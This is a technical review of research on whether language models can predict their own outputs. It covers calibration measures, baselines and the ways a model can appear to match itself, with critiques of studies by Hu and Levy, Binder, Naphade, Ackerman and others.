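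If the service returns only text, token probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, dividing the number of times each token appears by the number of samples. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this for Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces gave no log-probabilities at the time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested such estimates on OLMo-7B, an open model, and found correlations of 0.71, 0.85 and 0.92 with 1, 4 and 16 samples. That was good enough for the paper's purpose, which only required ranking the probabilities correctly, but total variation depends on the values themselves. If "cat" appears in 12 of 20 samples, the 95% Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) interval for its probability runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to sample many prompts and report averages than to try to measure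 the distance for each prompt precisely.

### Calibration

Binder and colleagues use a measure that pools prompts from the start. A model's self-predictions are calibrated if the responses it gives 70% of the time are, on average, the ones it predicts with probability 0.70. They adapt the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, who had GPT-3 state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. Lin and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into K bins, with equally many in each, and calculated

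MAD = (1/K) Σ |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where acc(b) is the share of answers in bin b that were correct and conf(b) is the average confidence.

In self-prediction, the model's prediction is compared with another probability, because there is no right or wrong answer to score. Several responses can also have the same property. For example, "cat" and "bat" both have "a" as their second letter. The adapted procedure is as follows.

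1. Sample direct responses to each prompt, and answers to the property question about it, at temperature 1. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and 20 samples of each kind.
2. Group the direct responses by the property, so that "cat" and "bat" go under "a" and "bear" under "e".
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, which gives 0.70 for "a" and 0.30 for "e".
4. Pool these probabilities over all prompts and sort them into equal-sized bins.
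5. In each bin, calculate the average direct probability and the average probability that the model gave the same properties in its predictions.
6. Take the absolute difference in each bin and average over the bins.

A bin with averages of 0.70 and 0.75 contributes 0.05. A lower MAD means better calibration. Binder and colleagues used MAD to compare models trained to predict themselves with models trained to predict other models.

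A low MAD does not establish that the two distributions agree on each prompt, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose that, when asked directly, a model gives one answer with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.30 on each of two prompts. When asked what it would say, it predicts 0.90 and 0.10 on the first prompt, and 0.50 and 0.50 on the second. Both predictions are off by a total variation distance of 0.20. But the predicted and actual probabilities both average 0.70 in the upper bin and 0.30 in the lower bin, so the MAD is zero. Under a proper scoring rule, reporting the true probabilities is the best strategy, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that MAD is not such a rule. In one of their tests, using the same confidence for every question gave a MAD of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the confidence that GPT-3 stated after fine-tuning.

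The choice of bins also affects the result. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that binning understates calibration error. For an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. In the adapted version, noise can instead overstate the error, because the method sorts by measured direct probabilities. With 20 samples per prompt, the highest bin collects cases in which chance raised the measured probability above the true one. A model that predicted its true probabilities exactly would seem to underestimate them in that bin, and its MAD would not be zero. MAD is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same prompts, with the same bins and number of samples, than as an absolute score.

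### Baselines

The weakest baseline is random guessing, which is right half the time about whether a response starts with a vowel and about one time in 26 about its second letter. But some answers are usually more common than others, so a model can beat random guessing by choosing common answers, even without any information about the particular prompt.

Binder and colleagues therefore use the most-common-answer baseline. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is 80% accurate, so 75% accuracy is a failure even though it is far above chance. Each model needs its own baseline because fine-tuning can change which answers are common. For a similar baseline for distributions, the experimenter averages the direct distributions over all prompts of one type and uses the average as a fixed forecast for each prompt. If this forecast's KL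 divergence from the direct distributions is as low as the wrapped run's, the wrapped answers carry no information about individual prompts.

Naphade and colleagues also use KL, but with a different baseline. They estimate how often a model picks each side of an ethical dilemma by averaging over ten chains of thought, then check whether the model's prediction of its choice is closer to that average than its immediate answer is. If it isn't, asking for a prediction gives no more information about the model's choice than asking the question directly.

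None of these baselines shows how much an unimportant change to the prompt would have shifted the distribution. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) describes a way to measure such shifts, in which five models are given ten tasks at two temperatures, each task with a standard prompt and a set of paraphrases. It compares whole outputs by their meaning, but the same sets of paraphrases would also work for comparing next-token distributions.

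Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, include a control of this kind, although they study conversation roles rather than wrapped prompts. They place the same text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system, and record the next-token distribution at each position in the text. Before comparing the distributions, they remove control tokens such as turn markers and renormalise. They take the median KL divergence over positions for each text and sum these medians over 75 texts. This sum measures how much the model's predictions depend on who supposedly wrote the text.

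The raw divergence between roles doesn't show whether the effect of role is large, so they compare it with the effect of changing one ordinary word. They keep the text in a user message and change a word in the sentence before it, using 32 pairs of words. For example, "The following is the hospital's record:" becomes "The following is the school's record:". In the models that could recognise their own messages when asked, changing the word had a median effect on the predictions 8% as large as changing the role from user to assistant. In the models that neither recognised their messages nor represented them distinctly, the figure was 81%, so changing the role affected their predictions hardly more than changing an ordinary word.

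The distribution can also shift without changing the answer. Li and colleagues asked seven model configurations for the last number in a message, and the models were at least 93% correct whether the message was their own or the user's.

The control is easily adapted to wrapped prompts. The experimenter puts a framing sentence before the direct prompt, changes one irrelevant word in that sentence, and measures KL between the two versions with the same tokens removed. "Hospital" and "school" differ in meaning, so this is a more demanding baseline than a pure paraphrase, and it makes sense to test some paraphrases as well. In the animal example, the divergence between the direct and wrapped prompts was 0.079 nats without "I". If changing a word typically moves the distribution by 0.07 nats, the wrapper has hardly more effect than a trivial edit. If the typical figure is 0.005, the wrapper's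 effect is about 16 times as large and needs an explanation.

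## How well models match themselves without training for it

Ordinary training might already make a model's answers to direct and wrapped prompts agree. To test this, researchers question models with no fine-tuning on self-prediction. Binder and colleagues call these models "untrained", though they have had all their usual training. The first results, from 2023, are mostly of historical interest because the models tested are now several generations old.

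### Asking for the next word

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probability a model gives to the next word of a sentence with the probability it gives to the same word when asked what comes next. In one example, the direct prompt is "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and the scored word is "wings". They ask in three ways. The simplest puts a question about the most likely next word before the sentence. Another starts with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and turns the question into an instruction. The third gives the sentence first, then asks for "the best next word" and ends with "Answer:". All three ask about language without mentioning the model's own output, but they test the same kind of agreement.

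Hu and Levy say that a model which did this task perfectly would have identical next-word distributions in both cases, but this is debatable. If the direct distribution gives "wings" a probability of 0.6 and "legs" 0.2, the correct reply to "What word is most likely to come next?" is always "wings". A model that perfectly reported its own most likely word would give "wings" a probability of 1 after the question, so its two distributions would differ. Some of the mismatch in experiments like this could therefore come from models answering the question as asked.

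The study used 384 simple sentences about familiar things and 222 items from news articles published in late March 2023, too recent to be in the models' training data. It tested three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. It excluded ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not give token probabilities for chat models at the time.

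The direct prompt nearly always gave the sentence's true last word a higher probability than the questions did. The exceptions on this task were Flan-T5 models. The smallest did best with the instruction, and the largest did fairly well with the third wording. Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in text before its developers fine-tuned it on instructions, so Hu and Levy had to put a gap at the end of the sentence to get a next-word probability. The direct prompt may therefore suit these models less well than the GPT models.

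To measure consistency, Hu and Levy calculated the correlation, over all items, between the true word's log-probability under the direct prompt and its log-probability under each question. The correlation was high for some wordings and weaker for those further from the direct prompt. It can be high even when the probabilities are far apart. If every log-probability were 3 lower after the question, the correlation would be 1, although each probability would be about a twentieth of its direct value. The measure also uses only one word's probability per sentence and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

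Two of the three wordings end with the unfinished sentence, so a model could ignore the question and continue the text. This would produce good agreement on those two and worse agreement on the third, where other words come between the sentence and the answer. The results roughly follow this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if a longer or more awkward question made the task harder.

In further experiments, the models had to choose the more plausible word to end a sentence, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the", or judge which sentences were grammatical. Agreement with the direct probabilities generally fell as the task moved away from predicting a word. Models did better when they saw both sentences in one question than when they judged each alone. Direct measurement wasn't always more accurate than asking. In a small test of sentence comparison in Chinese,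 GPT-3.5 gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability 60% of the time but chose it 80% of the time when asked.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The knowledge may still be in its next-word probabilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) revisits the comparison with word prediction and grammaticality. The explanation in its title is that questions place extra demands on small models. If that is right, some of the disagreement in 2023 arose because the models were weak at answering questions in general. Song and colleagues later tested much larger open models on similar material with better controls for self-knowledge.

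### Picking one's own words from a list

Chen and colleagues asked each model about its own output in their five-option test, where guessing scores 20%. They used 400 passages from Wikipedia articles created after the GPT-3 models' training data ended, and 400 opening lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The continuations ranged from one to six words.

The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 20% at every length. They also showed no preference for any other option, such as the real continuation or the words of a larger model. Davinci-003, the largest, scored between 26% and 31% on Wikipedia and between 30% and 37% on the dialogues. If a model recognises its own phrase on some questions and guesses on the others, a score of 31% means that it recognised only about 14% of its phrases, and 37% means about 21%.

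Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 separately, asking it to pick out its own continuation from a set that also held the real text and the continuations of the three smallest models. It was right 59.9% of the time on dialogues with six-word continuations. By the same calculation, it recognised about 50% of them. On Wikipedia it scored between 17.9% and 27.4%, which was no better than davinci-003, and its lowest score was slightly below chance. The researchers couldn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better on dialogues, partly because OpenAI had disclosed little about its training.

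One possible explanation is that GPT-4 recognised its own style. Its score rose with the number of words, as we would expect if longer phrases showed more of that style. A model that worked out its own continuation would benefit less from the extra words, because even the one-word options were all different. GPT-4's phrases also differed more from the other options on the dialogues (78% to 81% on average) than on Wikipedia (69% to 74%), measured by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one phrase into another. The solved examples before each question could also have taught GPT-4 its style.

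Results from davinci-001, an older large model, give some support to this explanation. On the dialogues, it tended to pick either its own continuation or that of curie-001, a smaller model from the same series. This would be expected if davinci-001 could recognise the style the two models share but couldn't predict its own exact words.

GPT-4 only had to recognise its phrase, so the 59.9% doesn't measure how often it would have written the same six words if asked to predict them. That rate could be far lower. It could in principle be higher, if the multiple-choice format made the task harder for GPT-4, but that seems less likely for GPT-4 than for the small models.

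### Separating refusals from wrong predictions

Binder and colleagues required models to produce an answer, usually a property of the response they would give, such as its second character. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B before fine-tuning them. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 32.6%, and the models as a group did about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

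However, these scores count refusals as wrong predictions, and about half of all replies to the hypothetical questions were refusals. If GPT-4o refused exactly half, it was right on about 65% of the questions it answered, which could be well above the baseline for those questions. Binder and colleagues note that fine-tuned models rarely refuse, so counting refusals as wrong hardly affects most of their main results, but it does affect the scores of models that weren't fine-tuned.

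Someone who asked these models about their own behaviour in 2024 would often have got no usable answer. The models may still have had information about their behaviour, despite the low score. Their developers may have trained them to say that they can't predict themselves, which would lower the score even if they could.

Another of their comparisons is less sensitive to refusals. They checked whether each untrained model's predictions matched its own responses better than they matched other models' responses. A refusal counts as wrong in both cases, so refusals make the difference smaller but can't easily reverse it. The difference was negligible for most models. Llama 70B and GPT-4o matched themselves better than they matched the others, but only GPT-4o also beat the most-common-answer baseline, and only slightly. These two models may have had a weak signal that the accuracy figures mostly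 hide.

The predicted probabilities were also far off. For the second character of the next animal in a list, Llama 70B's predictions had a mean absolute deviation of 23.0 percentage points from its actual distribution. Training reduced this to 8.7 points, so a model of this size can make much closer predictions.

Predict Tokens, a task in the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), asks for tokens rather than properties. The dataset measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Binder and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o before and after self-prediction training and found an improvement on Predict Tokens, which they describe as similar to their own property questions. GPT-4o's score over the whole dataset barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. The overall score would be a poor substitute for the Predict Tokens score, because most of the dataset's tasks have nothing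 to do with next tokens. For example, a model could know that it is a language model and what it can do without being able to name its next token.

### Predicting a word of a longer reply

Naphade and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracies. In their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, ten models not trained for the task had to predict the k-th word of their own reply to a creative writing prompt. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, and five other models scored at least as high.

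GPT-4o's 55.8% here can't be compared with the 32.6% that Binder and colleagues found, because the prompts, questions and scoring all differ. Naphade and colleagues also don't report how well always guessing the most common answer would score on this task, so we can't tell whether 55.8% is good. Always predicting a common opening such as "The" might score well on the first word.

They do argue that their prompts are hard to guess, because eleven models gave varied replies to them. As evidence, they compare the replies' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The two most similar replies to each prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the embeddings point in the same direction. This measures whole replies, so it gives little information about individual words. For example, two stories with completely different plots can both begin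 with "Once upon a time". The relevant check would measure how often the replies to a prompt have the same first, second or third word, and how often each model uses the same word in that position across prompts.

The missing baseline also makes it hard to compare models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 47.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.0% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 42.6%. The newest model may have scored lowest because it is the least able to predict its own output, or because it opens its replies in more varied ways, which would lower its score even if it were just as able as the others. A most-common-answer baseline for each model and word position would help considerably in telling these explanations apart.

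The scores also depend on whether k went up to 10 or only to 3, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Suppose a model predicts its first word correctly 90% of the time, its second 60% and its third 30%. Its average over three words is 60%, close to the best score in the table. If it is right 5% of the time on each of the next seven words, its average over ten words is 21.5%. A score of 60% might therefore be ordinary for three words but would be very good for ten, since the model would have to predict many of the later words correctly too.

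The number of predictions is unclear too. The paper lists 200 items for this task, but a score of 60.4% would then mean 120.8 correct answers, which is impossible with one prediction per item. All ten scores are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 predictions per model. With 500 independent predictions, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to separate Llama from Hermes but not to rank the top six models.

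Naphade and colleagues also had other models make the same predictions, but this control is more relevant to privileged access than to the raw level of agreement. The scores of 38.2% to 60.4% show that models can often name a word of their reply without training for the task. How much of this is due to common openings will remain unclear until someone reports a guessing baseline and scores for each k.

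Their ethical-dilemma test does have a baseline, the model's immediate answer. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than this baseline, in KL divergence, to the average result of its chains of thought. But the prediction prompt, unlike the one for the immediate answer, also mentions "a detailed, step-by-step" process and the model's "biases and tendencies", which alone might make the model give more cautious probabilities. Asking GPT-5.2 to predict how a different assistant would decide after careful thought would help test this.

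### Setting aside something already in the prompt

In the tests so far, the wrapped prompt contains everything in the direct prompt and little else. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, tests a harder task, in which the model reads a biasing detail and must then say what it would have decided without it. The direct prompt presents the same case with the detail removed, so the two answers can be compared.

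The main experiment has 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision has eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth, blinded version that mentions neither gender nor race. The researchers measured the next-token distribution directly, as the difference in logits between "yes" and "no", which equals the log odds of "yes". They then averaged the absolute gap between each answer and the blinded one, for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

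| What the model read in addition to the case | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to decide as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A blinded copy of the case, to consider on its own | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A gap of 1.34 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 4, and a gap of 5.46 by a factor of about 235. When the models were asked what they would have decided if blinded, their answers were further from their actual blinded decisions than their answers to the original question were.

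The last row of the table is the closest to an ordinary wrapped prompt. The conversation contains the full case and then the blinded version, and the model must imagine that it received only the blinded version. The gap is still larger than with no instruction, even though the conversation includes the exact text of the direct prompt. With the blinded copy included, race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on the answers on average. The models treated the groups more equally, but they did so by giving answers that differed, case by case, from those they gave when they saw only the blinded version.

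Logit gaps can exaggerate a disagreement, however. If the blinded logit difference is 5 and the predicted one is 14, the gap is 9, but the probability of "yes" has only risen from 0.993 to almost exactly 1, a total variation distance of under 0.01. If a longer prompt makes a model more confident in the answer it was already going to give, the gap grows even though the answer stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "if you didn't know" request also made "yes" much more likely, particularly when the blinded answer was "no". It would be useful to know how many answers changed, as well as how far the logits moved.

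The models also may not have taken the request as a prediction task. "What would you have decided if you didn't know this person's race?" can sound like an appeal to be fair, and a model that responds by being generous will say "yes" more often, as a person might. The cause hardly matters to an operator who wants an unbiased decision, but if a model misunderstood the question, its answers aren't evidence that it can't predict itself.

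The second experiment used 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user. Both models favoured whichever side the user claimed, by an average of 16.1 logits for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. When the models were told to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if they didn't know, Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 logits, while GPT-4.1 did so by between 2.5 and 6.6. So the instructions helped here, at least for the stronger model. But these are averages, and a model that favours the user less on average could still make large errors in both directions on individual disputes.

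When the models were instead given a blinded copy's answer, they mostly followed it, and in the loan-style decisions their gap was smaller than on the original question. So they were probably willing to give the blinded answer but couldn't reliably work it out from the prompt. Only two models were tested, neither of them recent, so this difficulty may not be general.

### Newer models

*Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, includes newer models and a property-prediction test in the style of Binder and colleagues. Before any self-prediction training, accuracy on categories of behaviour set aside for testing was as follows:

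- Qwen3-30B: 34.2%
- Llama-3.3-70B: 45.8%
- Gemma-4-31B: 52.9%
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 62.2%

Untrained self-prediction may be improving, since the two highest-scoring models are also the newest, but four models are too few to establish a trend. The scores also depend on how predictable each model's behaviour is and how often it answers in the right format. Training narrowed the range of scores to between 64.7% and 73.6%, and Qwen, which started with the lowest score, gained the most. Qwen may have scored low at first more because the kind of question was unfamiliar than because it lacked the information. Checking the refusal and format-error rates would help show whether the untrained gap between Qwen and DeepSeek reflects a difference in self-knowledge.

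*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (August 2026) uses four prompt templates that are helpful for the next round of tests. Two show the model a single prompt and ask it to predict its response, which is a plain comparison between direct and wrapped prompts. The other two show how a prompt was changed from an original version and ask the model to predict its response to the changed prompt. Only one of these also shows the model's answer to the original prompt.

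Comparing the last two would show how much a model relies on having seen an earlier answer. If a change to the prompt leaves the answer the same 80% of the time, a model that just repeats the answer it was shown will be 80% accurate. The cases where the answer changes are therefore the most informative. The tasks also extend beyond single words to code, school maths and responses to harmful requests, where a correct prediction would be more useful in practice than predicting the second letter of an animal's name.

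The accuracies from Chen, Binder and Naphade and their colleagues, and the four from *Strangers to Themselves*, don't include any Claude model, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-4o's poor results in 2024 don't show that these models would also do badly. Their greater ability at most other things isn't a safe guide either, because Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on the k-th word test than several newer models.

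## Three ways a model can match itself, and how to tell them apart

When a model responds "Togo" to the country prompt and also predicts that it would respond "Togo", it may have ignored the wrapper and answered the quoted question. It may have computed its own response internally and reported it, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Or it may have predicted what most language models would respond, and been right because its own response is common.

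Suppose most models say "Honduras" and this one says "Togo". Asked for the third letter of its response (the second is "o" either way), it answers "g" if it simulates itself and "n" if it guesses. It could also ignore the wrapper in two ways. If it drops the whole wrapper, it replies with a country instead of a letter. If it drops only "if you were asked", it is still being asked for the third letter of the next country, so it also answers "g".

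| How the model answers | Plain wrapped prompt | Property question | Prompt to which its response is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the whole wrapper | Match | Names the country, not the letter | Match, if the wrapped prompt is plain |
| Ignores only "if you were asked" | Match | Match | Match |
| Simulates itself | Match | Match | Match |
| Guesses what most models would say | Match if its response is common | Match if its response is common | Usually a mismatch |

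Self-simulation and ignoring only the words "if you were asked" have the same entry in every column of the table, which causes much of the disagreement about these experiments.

A high average score doesn't rule out guessing, because most of a model's responses may be common ones. The experimenter should therefore report accuracy separately for prompts where the model's response differs from other models' responses. The difference has to be reliable because, if the model says "Togo" in only one of twenty samples, even a perfect self-predictor would usually name another country.

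### Asking for a property

Binder and colleagues ask about properties of the output because a model can correctly answer "What would you output?" while ignoring everything before the quoted prompt. If it assigns 0.60 to "cat", 0.30 to "bear" and 0.10 to "bat" when prompted directly, it would produce the same probabilities here. When asked for the second character of its output, a perfect self-predictor would assign "a" a probability of 0.70, the total for "cat" and "bat". No token has that probability in the direct distribution, so the model can't get it by copying.

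A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that matching such a distribution takes any knowledge of it. If a black box returns whole numbers, you can reproduce the distribution of their last digits by running the box and keeping the last digit each time. Similarly, a model could pick an animal and spell it. This works if the model writes the animal down first, but not if it has to name the letter immediately. The network computes the probabilities without any randomness, and the random draw comes only afterward, so to give "a" a probability of 0.70, the network has to take both "cat" and "bat" into account. That is not trivial, but a model could do it while ignoring "if you were asked".

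The most likely second letter doesn't always belong to the most likely response. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.40, "cat" 0.35 and "bat" 0.25, the second letter is "o" at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it is "a" 60% of the time. A model that simulates only its top response would get the letter right at temperature zero but would get the most likely letter wrong at temperature 1. Binder and his co-authors say in their discussion that they trained their models only on the most likely response, yet the predicted probabilities still matched the actual ones fairly well.

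Models read tokens and have to learn spelling separately, so a model that predicts the wrong letter of its own answer may be bad at spelling rather than at self-prediction. The experimenter can check by asking for the third letter of "Honduras" with no hypothetical, or can avoid the problem by using properties that don't involve spelling, such as whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

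### Has training only taught a rephrasing?

In the LessWrong exchange, a reader felt that asking a hypothetical was closer to rewording the question than to testing introspection. The authors replied that models do poorly on these questions before fine-tuning, which would be odd if the hypothetical were only a rewording. A sceptic then suggested that fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the hypothetical as a rewording, and that before fine-tuning the model does something more complicated with it and answers poorly.

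When the authors pointed to the extra step of finding a letter, the sceptic replied that models were already known to do the same kind of task, such as naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". One of the authors then agreed that the words "if you were asked" don't matter much and that the important part is the question about the letter. He argued that the results were still new, because a second model trained on the first model's responses couldn't predict them as well as the first model could.

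The reply about letters refutes only the crude version of the objection, in which the model drops the whole wrapper, and not the version the sceptic held. The poor results before training are also weak evidence against the sceptic, because the sceptic's account predicts them and because the many refusals at that stage lowered the scores.

The comparison with a second model is a better argument, but only against guessing, since a model that only guessed what models in general say should have no advantage in predicting itself. A model that ignores the hypothetical and answers the quoted prompt should still have an advantage, because a different model would answer that prompt differently.

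The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Both sides describe a network that works out an answer to the quoted prompt and then finds a letter in it. They predict different results only when the response has properties that the answer lacks. For example, "Would your response be longer than 50 words?" and "Would you start with an apology?" are about the reply, so they can't be reworded as questions about the next country. If a model got these right on prompts where other models behave differently, it would be hard to say that it had only reworded the question. The sceptic asked for similar tests with longer responses, such as whether a model can tell, without writing a review of a violent film, that its review would be negative.

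The authors also argued that even the minimal strategy can teach a model something about itself. A person who imagines standing at the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several, may learn that they would pull it. This seems right, and an operator who wants to know what a model would do may not care how it gets a correct prediction. But the method matters when the quoted prompt is an instruction, because a model that has learned to ignore the hypothetical may carry out the instruction.

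### A game in which repeating the answer loses

One way to detect a model that ignores the wrapper is to ask for any answer except the model's own. Ackerman (2025) calls this the second chance game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model first answers a set of questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of them again and is told, sometimes falsely, that its earlier answer was incorrect and that it should choose a different one. It isn't shown the earlier answer. A model that just answers the question will tend to repeat its earlier answer and lose.

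Models sometimes change their answers merely because the wording around the question has changed. Ackerman therefore runs a neutral version, in which the message says that the earlier response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The score is

lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.375. The lift is 1 if the model predicts itself perfectly and 0 if it ignores the message.

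Many of the models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. With four options, a model that didn't know which answer it had given could change it 75% of the time by choosing at random. The models changed their answers much less often than that, so many of them must have repeated an answer they could have avoided by guessing.

A positive lift can have other causes, and Ackerman tested three of them on multiple-choice questions. Every model with a significant lift did better than chance on the questions it had originally got wrong, which it wouldn't have done by choosing at random. Most models favoured the option that had ranked second in their original distribution, which they wouldn't have done if they were choosing implausible options. If a model only made its choice noisier, its probabilities would be more spread out in the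 game than before, and this was the case for several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a lift that none of these causes explained on both the science questions and the general-facts questions.

The list of rival strategies omits guessing what most models would say. A model could succeed by avoiding the answer that any model would be likely to give, which is often its own. To test this, one could calculate the lift only on questions where the model's first answer was unusual. The message also hints that the obvious answer is wrong. One could compare it with a version saying that another assistant's answer was incorrect. If models change their answers just as often in that version, their success doesn't depend on the earlier answer being their own.

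### Guessing what any model would do

*Strangers to Themselves* gives the best evidence that guessing about models in general can account for self-predictions. The researchers asked twelve model configurations to predict their own rates of behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and also asked them the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When the models were shown the exact test items, their answers about AI agents in general had an average correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour, against 0.24 for their answers about themselves. The average of other models' self-predictions had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

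The study also found that each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. If the models were simulating themselves, the gap should have been much larger, at least where they behave differently from one another.

The result shows how a model can predict itself correctly from knowledge that isn't specific to it. But these questions are about rates over many situations, which a model can't find by simulating one response, so the result doesn't show that models also guess when asked for the next country in a list.

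It matters how differently the models behave in the first place. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates the share of a model's measurable behaviour that other models' behaviour doesn't explain:

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.44. The share ranged from about 0.04 for which school and university subjects a model finds hard to about 0.97 for following policies in agentic tasks. When the share is 0.04, a good guess about models in general does nearly as well as perfect self-knowledge, so a test can't tell the two apart. The same calculation would work for direct prompts, using the probability each model gives to a particular answer. It would show whether a set of prompts is worth using.

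Another solution is to choose questions that general knowledge doesn't help answer. Laine and colleagues asked models which of two decision rules they would follow in situations where both applied equally well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that every model Laine and colleagues tested did only marginally better than chance.

### Looking for the response inside the network

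Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself in two steps, as in the question about the president's mother. It first works out its response to the quoted prompt, without writing it down, and then finds the property in that response. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

If this account is right, the network must contain information about the response before it writes anything. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. They recorded these states at the end of a prompt, let the model respond, and trained probes (small separate networks, here with a single hidden layer) to predict features of the response from the states.

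In one of their tasks, the model wrote a story with an animal character, and the probe had to predict which of four animals would appear. The animal never came at the very start of the story, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the next token. Probes predicted the animal better than chance, as well as the final answer to questions the model was told to reason about first and whether that answer would be correct. They also predicted the length of the response, more accurately for chat models than for base models. Probes trained on one dataset kept some of their accuracy on another.

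Dong and colleagues also asked the models themselves to estimate the length and the animal. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and chat models did only slightly better, so the probes clearly outperformed both. This is roughly what we would expect if models have the information for the first step but are bad at the second. However, only the probes were trained for the task.

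The study has other limits as evidence for self-simulation. The states came from direct prompts, so they don't show that a wrapped run contains the same information. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. And some features of a response are easy to predict from the prompt. A request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for a date, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of request.

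*Strangers to Themselves* offers a similar hypothesis for why training on property questions works so well. The property of a single response is already in the hidden states, so training only has to connect it to the output. A rate over many situations isn't in the states of any single run, so training has nothing to connect. This fits the finding that property training greatly improved predictions about single prompts but hardly improved self-reported rates, whose correlation with behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper suggests ways to test the hypothesis, such as having the model write out its answer before the prediction. If that helps a lot, the model can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

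### Predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma

Naphade and colleagues looked further inside a model in their study of ethical dilemmas. They generated 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts, five relationships, five settings and five complications. They kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2. This selection suits the study because guessing how models in general would answer helps little when models disagree.

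The model states its probabilities for options A and B as numbers in its reply, so the study doesn't compare token probabilities. GPT-5.2's predictions scored better on KL divergence than its immediate answers, but a prompt that only made the model more cautious could have the same effect, because KL divergence heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the average after reasoning is 0.50 for each option. An immediate answer of 0.95 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.83 nats, while a cautious prediction of 0.60 and 0.40 has a divergence of 0.02. Comparing the predictions with a fixed forecast of 0.50 for every dilemma would show whether they reflect more than caution.

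Naphade and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen3-32B to find out what the prediction prompt changes, and saw the two runs diverge at layer 60. The runs may have differed earlier, because the logit lens applies the network's final output step to each layer's hidden state and only detects information that is already in a form this step can use.

They next looked at attention at layer 60. Attention weights add up to one and determine how much the network draws on the current token and each earlier one. In the immediate run, the last token's attention weight on itself was 0.059, compared with 0.008 in the predicting run, where attention was more spread out. Putting the attention pattern from the predicting run into the immediate run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in logits. So attention at this layer has some causal effect, but most of the shift comes from elsewhere.

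The paper calls this spreading "attention diffusion" and measures it with entropy, which is higher when the weights are more spread out. The text says entropy should be "meaningfully lower" in the predicting run, but the plotted results and their caption show it 0.5326 higher on average. "Lower" is probably a slip, since diffusion means higher entropy.

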